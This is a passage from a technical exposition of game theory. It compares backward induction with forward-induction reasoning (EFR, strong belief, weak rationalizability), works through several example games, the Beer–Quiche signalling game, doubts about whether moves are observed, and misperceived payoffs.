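| Ann goes on, Bob stops | 1 | 3 |
| Both go on, Ann stops at her second turn | 4 | 2 |
| Nobody ever stops | 3 | 5 |

Backward induction starts at Ann's second turn, where she would stop because she prefers 4 to 3. Bob would therefore stop at his turn to get 3 instead of 2, so Ann stops at once to get 2 instead of 1. In this game, EFR gives the same outcome and the same reply by Bob. Its first round removes Ann's plan to go on twice. In the second, Bob infers that if Ann goes on at her first turn, she plans to stop at her second, so he would stop. In the third, Ann anticipates this and stops at once.

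They reach it from different assumptions. For backward reasoning, Perea developed common belief in future rationality in *Belief in the Opponents' Future Rationality* (2014) and compared it with EFR in *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning*. At every point in the game, each player believes that her opponents will choose rationally now and later. She also believes that they always believe the same about their own opponents, and so on. So when Ann goes on, Bob expects her to take the 4 at her next turn, however he explains her first move.

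EFR assumes common strong belief in rationality, which Battigalli and Siniscalchi define through increasing degrees of sophistication. A player with the first degree is rational. A player with the second degree is rational and believes, for as long as the evidence permits, that her opponents are rational. A player with the third degree is rational and believes, for as long as the evidence permits, that her opponents have the second degree. If their moves contradict this, she falls back on the belief that they are at least rational. The strategies that survive each round of EFR are exactly those that a player with the corresponding degree could choose.

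In the three-move game, Bob initially assumes that Ann is as sophisticated as possible, so he expects her to stop at once. If she goes on, he has to drop part of that assumption. If she were rational and expected him to anticipate her next choice, she would have expected him to stop, and would have stopped first. Bob keeps the belief that she is rational and drops the belief that she foresaw his reply. He concludes that she expected him to go on and that she will stop at her next turn.

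The definition specifies the order in which Bob gives up these beliefs. Battigalli and Siniscalchi show that in some games Bob cannot both strongly believe that Ann is rational and, separately, strongly believe that she strongly believes in his rationality. A move may be compatible with each claim alone but not with the two together, and strong belief would then require Bob to be certain of both after seeing it. They avoid the contradiction by ranking the combined claim above the claim that Ann is rational. They also say that their result is not a blanket endorsement of EFR and that the revision policy it relies on is a strong assumption.

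Weak rationalizability drops the revision policy. There is common belief in rationality at the start of the game, but a player who sees something she was certain would not happen may revise her beliefs in any way. The procedure for computing it deletes strategies in rounds as before, but restricts only what each player believes at the start.

1. In round 1, delete every strategy that is not a best reply to any system of beliefs at the points the strategy does not rule out.
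2. In each later round, consider only systems that start with certainty that the opponents are using surviving strategies. Bayes' rule fixes later beliefs wherever it applies, and elsewhere they are free.
3. Stop when a round deletes nothing.

Round 1 removes only Ann's plan to go on twice, and round 2 removes nothing. Bob may start out certain that Ann will stop at once. If she then goes on, he can conclude that she will go on again, and his best choice is to continue if he thinks the chance of this is more than one third. Ann's best choice is to go on at the start if she thinks the chance that Bob will continue is more than one third.

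Play can therefore end in three places. Ann may stop at once, Bob may stop after Ann goes on, or both may go on and Ann then takes the 4. Only the ending in which nobody stops is excluded. If Ann takes the 4, both players are rational at every turn they reach, and both began with common belief in rationality. Bob was wrong about Ann twice, because he first expected her to stop and then expected her to go on again.

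| Concept | What Bob must believe if Ann goes on | Bob's reply | Possible endings for Ann and Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward rationalizability | Ann will choose rationally from now on | stops | (2, 0) |
| EFR | Ann's first move was part of a rational plan | stops | (2, 0) |
| Weak rationalizability | nothing, if he was certain that she would stop | either | (2, 0), (1, 3), (4, 2) |

The certainty in the last row is essential. If Bob had instead thought there was a 99% chance that Ann would stop at once and a 1% chance that she would go on and then stop, he would have used Bayes' rule after seeing her go on, become certain that she would stop next, and stopped too.

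### The dispute over common belief in rationality

Whether common belief in rationality leads to backward induction depends on how one reads the assumption. In *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge of Rationality* (1995), Robert Aumann proved that common knowledge of rationality implies the backward-induction outcome in perfect-information games without ties. His definition of rationality covers every node, including those that play never reaches. He reasons backward from the end of the game tree. Suppose Ann, being rational, would stop at her second turn. If Bob knows this, he would stop at his turn, and if Ann knows that, she stops at her first.

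Reny's earlier objection to EFR also applies to this argument. The second step assumes that Bob believes Ann is rational when he moves. But if Ann were rational and expected Bob to be rational and to believe that she was, she would have stopped, so common belief in the rationality of both is impossible by the time he moves. Reny showed in the early 1990s that a large class of games has nodes where this happens.

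Ken Binmore argued that whether Ann should go on depends on how Bob would interpret a move that no rational player was supposed to choose. He might take it as a sign that she is not rational and expect her to go on again. In the three-move game, he would then continue, and she would get 4 instead of 2. Ann cannot work out how Bob would explain her move just from the assumption that both players are rational and know it.

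Aumann answered that his theorem applies only when common knowledge of rationality holds. If Ann goes on, that condition did not hold, so the theorem does not cover what follows. He also regarded the condition as an ideal that real players rarely meet, and accepted that when it fails, the backward-induction choice may be irrational. This answers the objection to the theorem, but it gives little help in predicting how people will play when they may not meet the condition.

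In *Nash Equilibrium and Backwards Induction in Perfect Information Games* (1997), Elchanan Ben-Porath replaced common knowledge of rationality with common certainty of rationality at the start of the game. Certainty can turn out to be mistaken, and he showed that backward induction no longer follows. In games without ties, his assumption is equivalent to deleting weakly dominated strategies once and then repeatedly deleting strictly dominated ones. In the three-move game, the first deletion removes Ann's plan to go on twice. Bob's plan to go on is then worse than stopping if Ann goes on, but equally good if she stops at once. Because his plan is only weakly dominated, the later deletions don't remove it. The result is the same as under weak rationalizability.

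Robert Stalnaker also denied that common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction, even if rationality covers nodes that play does not reach. In *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* (2001), Joseph Halpern traced Stalnaker's disagreement with Aumann to the phrase "if play were to reach this node" and built a model in which each is right under his own reading of it. Aumann holds a player's beliefs about later moves fixed when the player considers a node that play was not expected to reach, while Stalnaker lets arrival at the node change them.

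Battigalli and Siniscalchi answered by specifying how the beliefs change. Under common strong belief in rationality, Bob can stop believing that Ann foresaw his reply, which avoids the contradiction. Perea's assumption avoids it because Bob can always expect rational play from that point on, however irrational Ann's first move was.

These proofs do not contradict one another, because they rest on different assumptions. Aumann, Perea, and Battigalli and Siniscalchi obtain the backward-induction outcome by limiting what a surprised player may believe about later play. Ben-Porath shows that the outcome is no longer guaranteed without that limit. Which result is the better guide to prediction depends on whether real players' beliefs would stay within the limit after a surprise, which no theorem can settle.

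### When players share an expectation about a reply

An outcome can depend on assumptions about belief even when backward induction and EFR agree on it. In the three-move game, for example, the prediction of an immediate stop fails if Bob may abandon his belief in Ann's rationality. A shared expectation can also change an EFR prediction, even if players keep using strong belief.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove their result for what they call belief-complete models, which include every combination of beliefs that players might hold about one another. If the players' background or culture rules some beliefs out, and everyone understands this, forward-induction reasoning can lead to a different prediction. The game below, which has no relevant ties, is an example.

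| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at once | 2 | 0 |
| Ann goes on, Bob stops | 1 | 2 |
| Both go on, Ann chooses up | 4 | 3 |
| Both go on, Ann chooses down | 0 | 1 |

Backward induction and EFR both predict that Ann and Bob go on and that Ann chooses up. Now suppose everyone takes it for granted that Ann is sure Bob would stop. If Ann is rational, she then stops at once. If she goes on, Bob cannot explain her move by assuming that she is rational and holds that belief. If he concludes that she is irrational, he may fear that she will choose down, and stopping would then be better for him. Ann's expectation is then consistent with everything the players believe about each other, and the game ends with 2 for her and 0 for him.

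Backward reasoning does not permit this. Bob would have to expect Ann to choose up at her next turn, whatever he thought of her first move, so he would go on and her expectation would be false. The result also depends on which belief Bob gives up first. Catonini explains that in one version of forward induction under such restrictions, Bob gives up his belief that Ann is rational. In another, he keeps that belief and gives up the idea that she held the expected belief, so he would explain her move as an attempt to get 4 and go on.

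Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012), in *Forward induction reasoning revisited*, characterize all the behaviour that common strong belief in rationality can produce across such backgrounds. That behaviour need not match the EFR prediction. For perfect-information games without relevant ties, however, Battigalli, Alfredo Di Tillio and Dov Samet showed in 2013, under closely related assumptions, that the path of play must belong to a Nash equilibrium. Stopping at once meets that condition here, because Ann does best to stop if Bob plans to stop. In the three-move game, an immediate stop is the only Nash equilibrium outcome, so a shared background of this kind could not change the outcome.

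Catonini traces the problem to expectations about moves that end up off the path. Once all of Ann's rational strategies have her stop immediately, later rounds no longer test whether Bob would really stop if she went on. An expectation about the path alone is still tested. Suppose everyone expects only that Ann will stop immediately, with no shared view about what Bob would do otherwise. If Ann went on, Bob would infer that she planned to reach 4, and he would go on too. Ann would foresee this and go on, so the expectation that she will stop cannot hold. Catonini proves more generally that, in games where players see all past moves, even if some moves are simultaneous, a shared belief in a particular path can narrow the set of EFR outcomes but never add to it.

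## Checking games with simultaneous or hidden moves

In games with perfect information and no relevant ties, backward induction and EFR predict the same outcome, so an analyst who only wants to know the outcome can use backward induction alone. Hiding a single move can make the two predictions differ, even when the players know each other's payoffs.

### A coordination game with an outside option

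Ann can stay out, which gives each player a payoff of 2, or enter. If she enters, she chooses up or down while Bob chooses left or right, and neither sees the other's choice. Both want to coordinate, but they prefer different ways of doing so.

| After Ann enters | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: up | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: down | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Ann has four strategies: out–up, out–down, in–up and in–down. If she thinks Bob will play left with probability q, up is worth 3q to her and down is worth 1 − q. Up is better than down when q is above one quarter, but entering beats staying out only when q is above two thirds. Bob prefers left only if he thinks the probability of up is above three quarters.

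Under backward rationalizability, round 1 removes in–down because it gives Ann at most 1, while staying out gives her 2. Out–down survives because Ann would stay out if she thought Bob was unlikely to choose left, and with that belief she would choose down if she had gone in. Both of Bob's choices also survive.

Round 2 removes nothing. When Ann enters, Bob may still expect down, because in–down prescribes the same play from that point on as out–down, which is still on the list. He can believe this only if he had been certain that she would stay out. Otherwise, Bayes' rule would leave him with in–up, the only entering strategy on the list. Since Bob may choose left or right, Ann may enter or stay out. Three endings are possible: she stays out, she enters and they coordinate on (3, 1), or she enters hoping for left and he chooses right, which gives both of them 0.

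Subgame-perfect equilibrium allows two of these. The part of the game after entry has three equilibria: up with left, down with right, and a mixed one in which Ann chooses up with probability 3/4 and Bob chooses left with probability 1/4. Ann's payoffs in them are 3, 1 and 0.75, so she enters only if she expects the first. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out the miscoordination because Ann cannot be wrong about Bob's choice in equilibrium.

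EFR also begins by deleting in–down. In round 2, in–up is Ann's only remaining strategy that enters, so Bob must expect up if she enters, and EFR deletes right. In round 3, Ann expects left, so entering would give her 3, and EFR deletes both strategies that stay out.

| Concept | Possible endings |
|---|---|
| Backward rationalizability | (2, 2), (3, 1), (0, 0) |
| Subgame-perfect equilibrium | (2, 2), (3, 1) |
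| EFR | (3, 1) |

The two kinds of reasoning can give different predictions because the game after entry has more than one sensible solution. Looking ahead does not tell Bob which one to expect. The only other thing he knows is that Ann gave up 2 to enter, from which he can infer that she is not planning to settle for 1. This inference requires Bob to know what staying out was worth to Ann. *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1993) found only limited support for the inference in the laboratory.

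### Redrawing the tree

The backward prediction also depends on how the analyst represents the game. Suppose Ann has a third option after going in, a lottery that takes both players back out with probability three quarters, giving them 2 each, and commits her to up with probability one quarter. The lottery adds nothing to what she can bring about, because she could already do this by drawing lots before the game.

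| After Ann goes in | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: up | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: lottery | 2.25, 1.75 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Ann: down | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Down is now worse for Ann than the lottery whatever Bob does, so Bob can rule out Down without considering why she went in. Left is his best reply to both of her remaining options, so Ann goes in and gets 3. Backward rationalizability and subgame perfection now predict only (3, 1), as EFR already did.

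An analyst who thinks such a change should never matter can require a solution concept to ignore it. Kohlberg and Mertens argued for such requirements in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (1986) but did not offer a full set of axioms. In *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, Govindan and Wilson (2025) take a solution to be a connected set of Nash equilibria and impose three axioms. First, each solution must contain a quasi-perfect equilibrium, which is a form of backward induction based on small mistakes by opponents. Second, adding strategically irrelevant strategies must not change the solutions. Third, adding irrelevant players must not change them either. They prove that, for all but exceptional payoffs, every outcome selected under these axioms is stable under the definition Mertens gave after the 1986 paper.

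So the forward-induction answer can follow from backward induction plus the requirement that the solution not depend on how the game is presented. This is a good argument for (3, 1) if the tree is only one convenient description of the situation. It is weaker if Ann does make two separate decisions and has no such lottery, because Bob's beliefs between those decisions are then part of the situation itself. Govindan and Wilson also concede that checking stability in an application is "a forbidding task".

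### How far the perfect-information result extends

Part of the earlier result survives. Every ending that EFR allows is still backward-rationalizable, though the converse fails, as the outside-option game shows. Chen and Micali and Perea reached similar conclusions, and the version by Catonini has these conditions:

- The game is finite and has no chance moves.
- The players know one another's payoffs.
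- At every stage, all players see everything that happened at earlier stages. Moves within a stage may be simultaneous.

The proof must show that every path that survives EFR also survives any less demanding order of deletion. A path can fail only if some player has a deviation that makes her better off whatever response she expects from the others. Because the deviation surprises them, they might respond with any continuation that has survived so far. Catonini works from the shortest subgames to longer ones to show that the same deviation would then also have been attractive under EFR, so the path could not have survived EFR.

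An analyst can therefore solve the game backwards first. If only one ending remains, EFR must give it too. If several remain, EFR may rule some out, so she has to run it separately.

A game that Catonini and Penta take from Perea illustrates the procedure. Ann can stay out, which gives payoffs of (4, 0), or enter the following game.

| After Ann enters | Bob: f | Bob: g | Bob: h |
|---|---|---|---|
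| Ann: c | 2, 3 | 5, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Ann: d | 3, 1 | 2, 3 | 2, 0 |
| Ann: e | 1, 4 | 1, 3 | 6, 0 |

Working backwards, we eliminate h because it always gives Bob 0, and then e because it gives Ann only 1 against Bob's remaining actions. We can't eliminate anything else. Ann may enter and choose c if she expects g, and Bob may choose g if he expects d, or f if he expects c. The possible outcomes are (4, 0), (5, 1) and (2, 3).

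Under EFR, if Ann enters, Bob infers that she expects more than the 4 she gave up. Choosing d could never give her more than 3, so he concludes that she is aiming for 5 with c or 6 with e. Bob does better with f than with g against either move. Ann foresees that he would choose f, which would give her at most 2 from c or e, so she stays out.

The only subgame-perfect equilibrium also has her staying out, because the only equilibrium after entry is mixed and gives her 2.75. EFR therefore agrees with equilibrium here, whereas in the coordination game it excluded an equilibrium outcome. Backward rationalizability is more permissive than EFR in this game.

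Catonini and Penta explain why by letting players' beliefs vary while their payoffs stay the same. In their construction, one type of Ann enters because she is sure she faces a type of Bob who plays g. That type of Bob plays g because he is sure he faces a type of Ann who would have stayed out and planned d. Each does what is best given these beliefs, and each type's strategy is part of an equilibrium of the enlarged model. A model with only one possible set of beliefs per player rules this out, so an analyst who relies on subgame perfection assumes more than that payoffs are known.

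### When a shared expectation changes the answer

When players share an expectation about a reply, such as one set by local custom, forward induction can allow an outcome that EFR excludes, as in the last perfect-information game.

The same thing happens in the coordination game if everyone takes it for granted that Ann is sure Bob would choose right. Entering would then give her at most 1, so round 1 eliminates every strategy that enters, including in–up. Since none of her surviving strategies enters, Bob can expect down and choose right if she enters anyway. Ann therefore stays out, whereas EFR without the custom predicts only (3, 1).

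Bob had to choose left because of in–up, which the added assumption deleted early. Strong belief restricts a player only while at least one of the opponent's remaining strategies fits what the player has seen, so deleting strategies can loosen the restriction. The set of outcomes can even grow. If Ann had two equally good ways of staying out, the custom would allow two outcomes where EFR alone allows one.

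Battigalli and Friedenberg use extensive-form best response sets to characterize play across all such backgrounds. A collection of strategies is such a set if each strategy in it is a best reply to some beliefs under which the player strongly believes that opponents play strategies in the collection, and if the collection also includes every other best reply to those beliefs. In the coordination game, one set contains in–up and left, and others have Ann staying out. None produces (0, 0). If a set includes in–up, Bob is certain of up when Ann enters, so he chooses left. Forward induction therefore allows an analyst who knows nothing about local customs to rule out miscoordination, whereas backward rationalizability does not.

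An expectation about the path of play is safer than one about a reply. Suppose Ann chooses north or south while Bob simultaneously chooses west or east. If they choose north and west, or south and east, each player gets 2. If they choose south and west, each gets 0. If they choose north and east, they make another simultaneous choice.

| After north and east | Bob: L | Bob: C | Bob: R |
|---|---|---|---|
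| Ann: U | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: M | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Ann: D | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

In this example from Catonini, EFR removes D, then R, then M, then C. This leaves U and L for the second stage, and each player can still make either move at the first.

Now suppose both players expect north and west. Bob would get 2 from west, so he would choose east only in the hope of 3, which he could get only with R. If Ann sees east, she therefore expects R and plans M. Bob realizes that she would never choose D, so he cannot gain by choosing east. The expectation thus narrows the EFR outcomes to north and west, but it also changes Ann's planned reply to east to M, which EFR had deleted.

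In the published version, Catonini's theorem about expected paths also covers a shared belief about how likely each ending is. Another safe option is Selective Rationalizability (Catonini 2019), a kind of forward induction in which a surprised player gives up the shared expectation before the belief in rationality. Players finish the EFR deletions first and apply their shared expectations only to what remains, so the result can never add to EFR. In the coordination game, the custom would have no rational basis under this concept, because a Bob who reads Ann's entry this way would choose left. Which version fits depends on whether the real Bob would sooner doubt Ann's rationality or the custom.

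### Signals: Beer–Quiche

A player may also hide who she is. In Beer–Quiche, a game by In-Koo Cho and David Kreps, Ann is strong with probability 90% and weak with probability 10%, and only she knows which. She has beer or quiche for breakfast. Bob sees her choice and either fights her or leaves her alone. In the version below, Ann gets 1 for having the breakfast she likes and 2 more if Bob leaves her alone, while Bob wants to fight only a weak Ann.

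| Ann's type and breakfast | Bob leaves | Bob fights |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, beer | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Strong, quiche | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Weak, beer | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Weak, quiche | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In one sequential equilibrium, both types have beer. Bob learns nothing from this and leaves because she is probably strong, but he would fight anyone who had quiche. In another, both types have quiche and Bob would fight anyone who had beer. Both equilibria depend on Bob taking the unexpected breakfast as a sign of weakness, which sequential equilibrium permits.

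Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion tests such beliefs in three steps.

1. For a signal that nobody sends in equilibrium, find the types who could not gain by sending it, however favourably Bob responded.
2. Let Bob's belief after that signal give those types probability zero, provided that some other type remains.
3. Reject the equilibrium if a remaining type would then be sure to gain by sending the signal.

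In the equilibrium where both types have quiche, a weak Ann gets 3 and could get at most 2 from beer, while a strong Ann gets 2 and could get 3 from beer. Bob should therefore take beer as a sign of strength and leave. A strong Ann would then switch to beer, so the equilibrium fails. In the equilibrium where both types have beer, Bob should by the same test attribute quiche to a weak Ann. He is then right to fight if he sees quiche, so the equilibrium stands.

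This is the same inference as in the coordination game, with quiche as the outside option. Quiche is worth 3 to a weak Ann and 2 to a strong one, so only a strong Ann would give it up for beer. But these values come from the equilibrium. Without the equilibrium, backward rationalizability and EFR both allow either breakfast for either type, even if everyone knows the 90% figure. A strong Ann may have quiche because she expects Bob to fight beer drinkers, and a weak Ann may have beer because she expects him to fight quiche eaters. The criterion therefore requires that players already share an expectation about the path. Catonini notes that Battigalli and Siniscalchi justified an iterated version of the criterion by adding such expectations to strong belief.

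Milchtaich (2026), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, objects to letting the analyst pick one convenient belief. In an agnostic sequential equilibrium, each player's strategy must remain optimal under every belief consistent with the equilibrium. The analyst finds these beliefs by looking for parsimonious explanations, which assume no more departures from the equilibrium than are needed to reach the point in question. Such beliefs are always compatible with everyone following the equilibrium from then on. Kreps and Ramey had shown that beliefs in a sequential equilibrium can lack this property.

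If both types of Ann are supposed to have beer, the two parsimonious explanations for quiche are that a strong Ann deviated or that a weak one did. Bob should leave if she is strong and fight if she is weak, so no reply is optimal under both explanations and the equilibrium is not agnostic. The quiche equilibrium fails for the same reason. Milchtaich then considers discarding explanations that make no sense given the deviator's interests. In the beer equilibrium, this rules out a strong Ann choosing quiche, so fighting becomes optimal under every remaining belief. Restricting beliefs makes the agnostic test easier to pass but ordinary sequential equilibrium harder to sustain. Milchtaich finds that the two concepts may then coincide in Beer–Quiche.

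Without that extra step, the agnostic test ignores payoffs, so it cannot replace forward induction. In the coordination game, suppose Ann stays out but plans to play down if she enters, and Bob plans to play right. If Bob gets to move, a single departure from Ann's plan, her entry, is enough to explain it. He still believes the rest of her plan, so right remains optimal and the equilibrium passes the test. If the analyst instead draws Ann's options as a single choice among out, up and down, then up and down become competing explanations for Bob's move, and the same equilibrium fails.

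Some games have no agnostic equilibrium. For these, Milchtaich proposes a set-valued version that leaves some replies open. It can still predict the outcome, for instance when staying out is best for Ann whatever Bob would do.

### When players are unsure who sees what

In the coordination game, both players knew that neither would see the other's choice. If Bob could see whether Ann chose up or down before he chose, he would match her, so she would enter and choose up. If Ann could instead see Bob's choice before choosing up or down, he would choose right and leave her with 1, so she would stay out. Backward rationalizability and EFR both predict (3, 1) in the first case and (2, 2) in the second.

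Fairly small doubts have the same effect. Suppose both players know that, with probability s, Bob will see Ann's choice before making his own. Even if Ann is sure that he would choose right when he sees nothing, up gives her 3s on average and down gives her 1. Once s is above one third, up is better whatever she expects. Bob can then rule out down just by looking ahead, so he chooses left when he sees nothing, and Ann enters under both concepts.

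Suppose instead that Ann will see Bob's choice with probability r. If Bob expects Ann to choose up when she doesn't see his move, left gives him 1 and right gives him 3r. He therefore prefers right when r is above one third, and his preference is stronger if he expects down. Ann then stays out under both concepts, so the EFR prediction of (3, 1) fails. When r is below one third, the concepts disagree as before.

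Peio Zuazo-Garin examined such doubts in games that backward induction can solve. In 2017 he showed that players reach the backward-induction outcome regardless of which moves they actually see, if they are rational and there is common strong belief that their opponents are rational, see every move and believe that they do.

Penta and Zuazo-Garin (2021), in *Rationalizability, Observability and Common Knowledge*, show that doubt about whether a move is hidden can matter even when it arises only in the players' beliefs about each other's beliefs. They start from a two-player game in which each player moves once, and they let the players be unsure whether the moves are simultaneous or one player sees the other's. Suppose Ann moves first in the coordination game without the outside option, Bob doesn't see her move, and both know this. But Bob thinks that Ann thinks it is common belief that he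 sees her move. He therefore expects up and chooses left. If Ann knows that he thinks this, she chooses up. If Bob knows that she knows, he chooses left, and so on. The players can agree through any finite number of levels that the move is hidden and still have only one reasonable way to play.

Their reasoning concept assumes that there is common belief in rationality and that a player who sees the other's move always replies optimally to it. It doesn't use forward induction. To find the predictions that don't depend on fine details of the players' beliefs, an analyst can proceed as follows.

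1. List each player's Stackelberg action, which is her best choice if she moves first and the other player sees it.
2. Add an action if it is a player's only best choice under some probability that the other sees it, when she expects him to reply optimally if he does and to use listed actions if he does not.
3. Repeat until no action qualifies.
4. Starting from the listed actions, delete those that are not a best reply to any belief about the other player's remaining actions.

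The last step describes the case where both players believe the moves are simultaneous. Penta and Zuazo-Garin prove that no sharper prediction is robust to doubts about observation. They also prove that for generic beliefs, meaning all but exceptional cases, common belief in rationality gives each player a single prediction. Their proofs assume that every action has only one best reply and that no player is indifferent between two of her own actions when the other player replies optimally to each.

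In unanimity games, players gain only if they choose matching actions. In one of Penta and Zuazo-Garin's examples, they can match in three ways, with payoffs of (4, 2), (2, 4) and (1, 1). If the moves are known to be simultaneous, every action is rationalizable. If either player might see the other's move, then for generic beliefs each chooses an action from one of the two Stackelberg outcomes, (4, 2) and (2, 4), so the actions leading to (1, 1) are ruled out. The players may still fail to match, because each may pursue the outcome she prefers. If only the first mover's action might be seen, they coordinate on the outcome she prefers, whether or not the second mover sees her action. By this argument, moving first can give a player an advantage that textbooks attribute to having her move observed.

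The result is even stronger for zero-sum games that have an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. The table shows Ann's payoffs in an example game; Bob's are the same numbers with the sign reversed.

| | Bob: L | Bob: C | Bob: R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: U | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| Ann: M | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ann: D | −2 | −1 | 2 |

If the moves are known to be simultaneous, rationalizability excludes nothing, because U is best against L, L against D, D against R, and R against U, while M and C are best replies to each other. But if Ann moved first and Bob could see her choice, she would lose 3 with U and 2 with D, so she would choose M. By the same reasoning, Bob would choose C if he moved first and Ann could see his choice. Since M and C are best replies to each other, adding best replies to them brings in no other actions. Generic doubts about whether moves are observed therefore lead Ann to M and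 Bob to C, which also guarantee each of them the best worst-case payoff. Common belief in rationality alone could not justify restricting play to these cautious actions.

An action can matter to these predictions even if nobody would take it. In another of Penta and Zuazo-Garin's games, Ann's action U is never a best reply. M is better against L and C, and D is better against R.

| | Bob: L | Bob: C | Bob: R |
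|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: U | 4, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: M | 6, 0 | 2, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: D | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the moves are known to be simultaneous, U drops out, then L, so Ann may play M or D and Bob may play C or R. But with U in the game, Ann's Stackelberg action is U, because Bob would answer it with L and give her 4. The robust prediction is then M and C, which excludes D and R. If U is deleted from the model, her Stackelberg action becomes D, and the prediction includes D and R again. Deleting a dominated action before checking for doubts about observation can therefore change the prediction.

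All these results assume that payoffs are common knowledge. Penta and Zuazo-Garin point out that real players may also be unsure of payoffs. If the players consider it possible, for each action, that the payoffs make it dominant, then every action is on the list. Doubts about observation then rule out nothing more than ordinary rationalizability does.

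## Testing a prediction against mistaken payoffs

The tests so far have mostly assumed that the players know one another's payoffs. An analyst can often verify the rules of a game, including who moves when and how much money each ending pays, but she cannot observe how much a player values an ending. In *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments*, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2021) therefore assume that the rules are common knowledge but let players be wrong about the payoffs and about what others believe the payoffs are.

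An analyst can look for the mistakes that would overturn a prediction in three steps.

1. Change the payoffs and let both players know the new ones. Record how far each payoff can move before the prediction changes.
2. List the payoffs that the players treat as possible. Keep the list fixed and change the probabilities that they attach to its entries before play.
3. Change the list. Add payoffs that a player might consider only after a surprise, then let the players disagree about what the list contains.

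Game theorists call the list the payoff structure. The last two steps differ because a surprised player can change her mind about which payoffs on the list are true, but she cannot consider payoffs outside it.

### How far the payoffs can move

In the coordination game with an outside option, up and left together give (3, 1), down and right together give (1, 3), and a mismatch gives both players 0. Staying out previously gave Ann 2. Suppose it now gives her x, and both players know x.

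| Value of staying out to Ann | Backward rationalizability | EFR |
|---|---|---|
| above 3 | Ann stays out | Ann stays out |
| between 1 and 3 | Ann stays out, (3, 1) or (0, 0) | (3, 1) |
| between 0.75 and 1 | any ending | any ending |
| below 0.75 | any ending after entry | any ending after entry |

EFR selects (3, 1) only while x is between 1 and 3. Below 1, Ann might enter hoping for down and right, so Bob can no longer infer her plan from her entry. Above 3, the option is worth more than anything she could get by entering. The other boundary, 0.75, is the least she can expect from entering if she then makes her best choice, and it applies when she thinks Bob will play left with probability one quarter.

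The forward inference therefore holds only if Ann's payoff from stopping at once lies between two bounds. It must be more than the most she could get from the plan that Bob is supposed to rule out, and less than the most she could get from the plan that he is supposed to attribute to her. In the four-move game used for the calculations, these bounds are 2 and 4. Between them, EFR predicts that Bob will continue if Ann does. Below 2, it predicts that he will stop. Above 4, no rational plan explains her decision to continue, and EFR allows either reply. Backward induction predicts that he will stop in all three cases.

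In the coordination game with x at 2, EFR still selects (3, 1) even if every payoff is off by less than one half, in any direction, as long as both players know the true values. This selection requires only that Ann rank the outcome of up and left above staying out, and staying out above anything that down could give her, and that Bob prefer left if he expects up. Guarino's result about rankings gives a similar assurance for perfect-information games without relevant ties.

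### Adding a payoff that explains the surprise

Now suppose that staying out is worth 2 to Ann, but before play Bob gives a small probability ε to its being worth 0.

In round 1, EFR deletes in–down for an Ann whose option is worth 2, as before. An Ann with a worthless option always enters and may then choose up or down, since each is best under some belief about Bob. When Bob sees Ann enter, he can suppose that she gave up 2 and is aiming for 3, or that she had nothing to give up and is planning down. She is rational under both explanations, so strong belief in rationality does not favour either.

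Bayes' rule does not settle the matter. Let e be the probability, in Bob's view, that an Ann with the valuable option enters, and suppose he expects an Ann with the worthless one to play down. After entry, he gives down a probability of

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)e).

He prefers right when this probability is above one quarter, that is, when e is below 3ε/(1 − ε). If ε is 1%, he chooses right as long as he thinks that an Ann with the valuable option enters less than about 3% of the time. However small ε is, he may be certain that such an Ann stays out. He then concludes from entry that her option is worthless, so right survives. An Ann with the valuable option who expects right stays out, and no later round removes anything more. If her option is worth 2, EFR now allows the same outcomes as backward rationalizability: she stays out, she coordinates with Bob on (3, 1), or she enters and gets 0.

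Setting ε to zero does not restore the selection. If Bob is surprised, he may turn to any payoff on the list, including one he ruled out at the start. But most additions to the list do not affect the selection. If Ann's option is worth 1.5 or 2.5, she would never enter in order to play down, and if it is worth 5, she would never enter at all. Entering to play down is rational only if her option is worth 1 or less.

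The analyst can therefore check only the plans that EFR deletes, instead of imagining everything a player might want. For each one, she can ask which payoffs would make it sensible and whether a surprised opponent would think of them. For example, a job applicant who turns down another offer and keeps negotiating shows that she expects better terms, but only if the employer is sure the other offer was worth having.

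### When players disagree about the list

Adding 0 to the list was a large change, even though Bob thought 0 improbable. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin show that a very small change can also matter if the players disagree about it.

They introduce the idea with a naval battle of 1597, in which 13 Korean ships faced a Japanese fleet of more than 120 in a strait where the current periodically reverses. It did not occur to the Japanese commanders that the current would reverse, even after they saw a skilled admiral who knew the strait choose to fight there against such odds. Each player in the model is limited in a similar way. She has her own payoff structure, a view of her opponent's, a view of her opponent's view, and so on. During play she can revise her beliefs within these limits, but not the limits themselves.

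Their example also works in the three-move game from the perfect-information section, with Ann's payoff from stopping at once raised from 2 to 4.

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at once | 4 | 0 |
| Ann goes on, Bob stops | 1 | 3 |
| Both go on, Ann stops at her second turn | 4 | 2 |
| Nobody ever stops | 3 | 5 |

If these payoffs are common knowledge, both concepts predict that Ann stops at once. The backward induction argument is the same as before. Under EFR, going on twice is irrational for Ann because it gives her at most 3. Going on once and then stopping is rational only if she is certain that Bob will go on, and even then it gives her 4, the same as stopping at once. Since only this plan makes her first move rational, Bob expects her to stop next and stops himself.

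Now suppose Ann's payoff from stopping at once is 4 − 1/n, where n is large. Bob believes it is common knowledge that this payoff is 4 + 1/n, and Ann knows he believes this. As n grows, both values approach 4.

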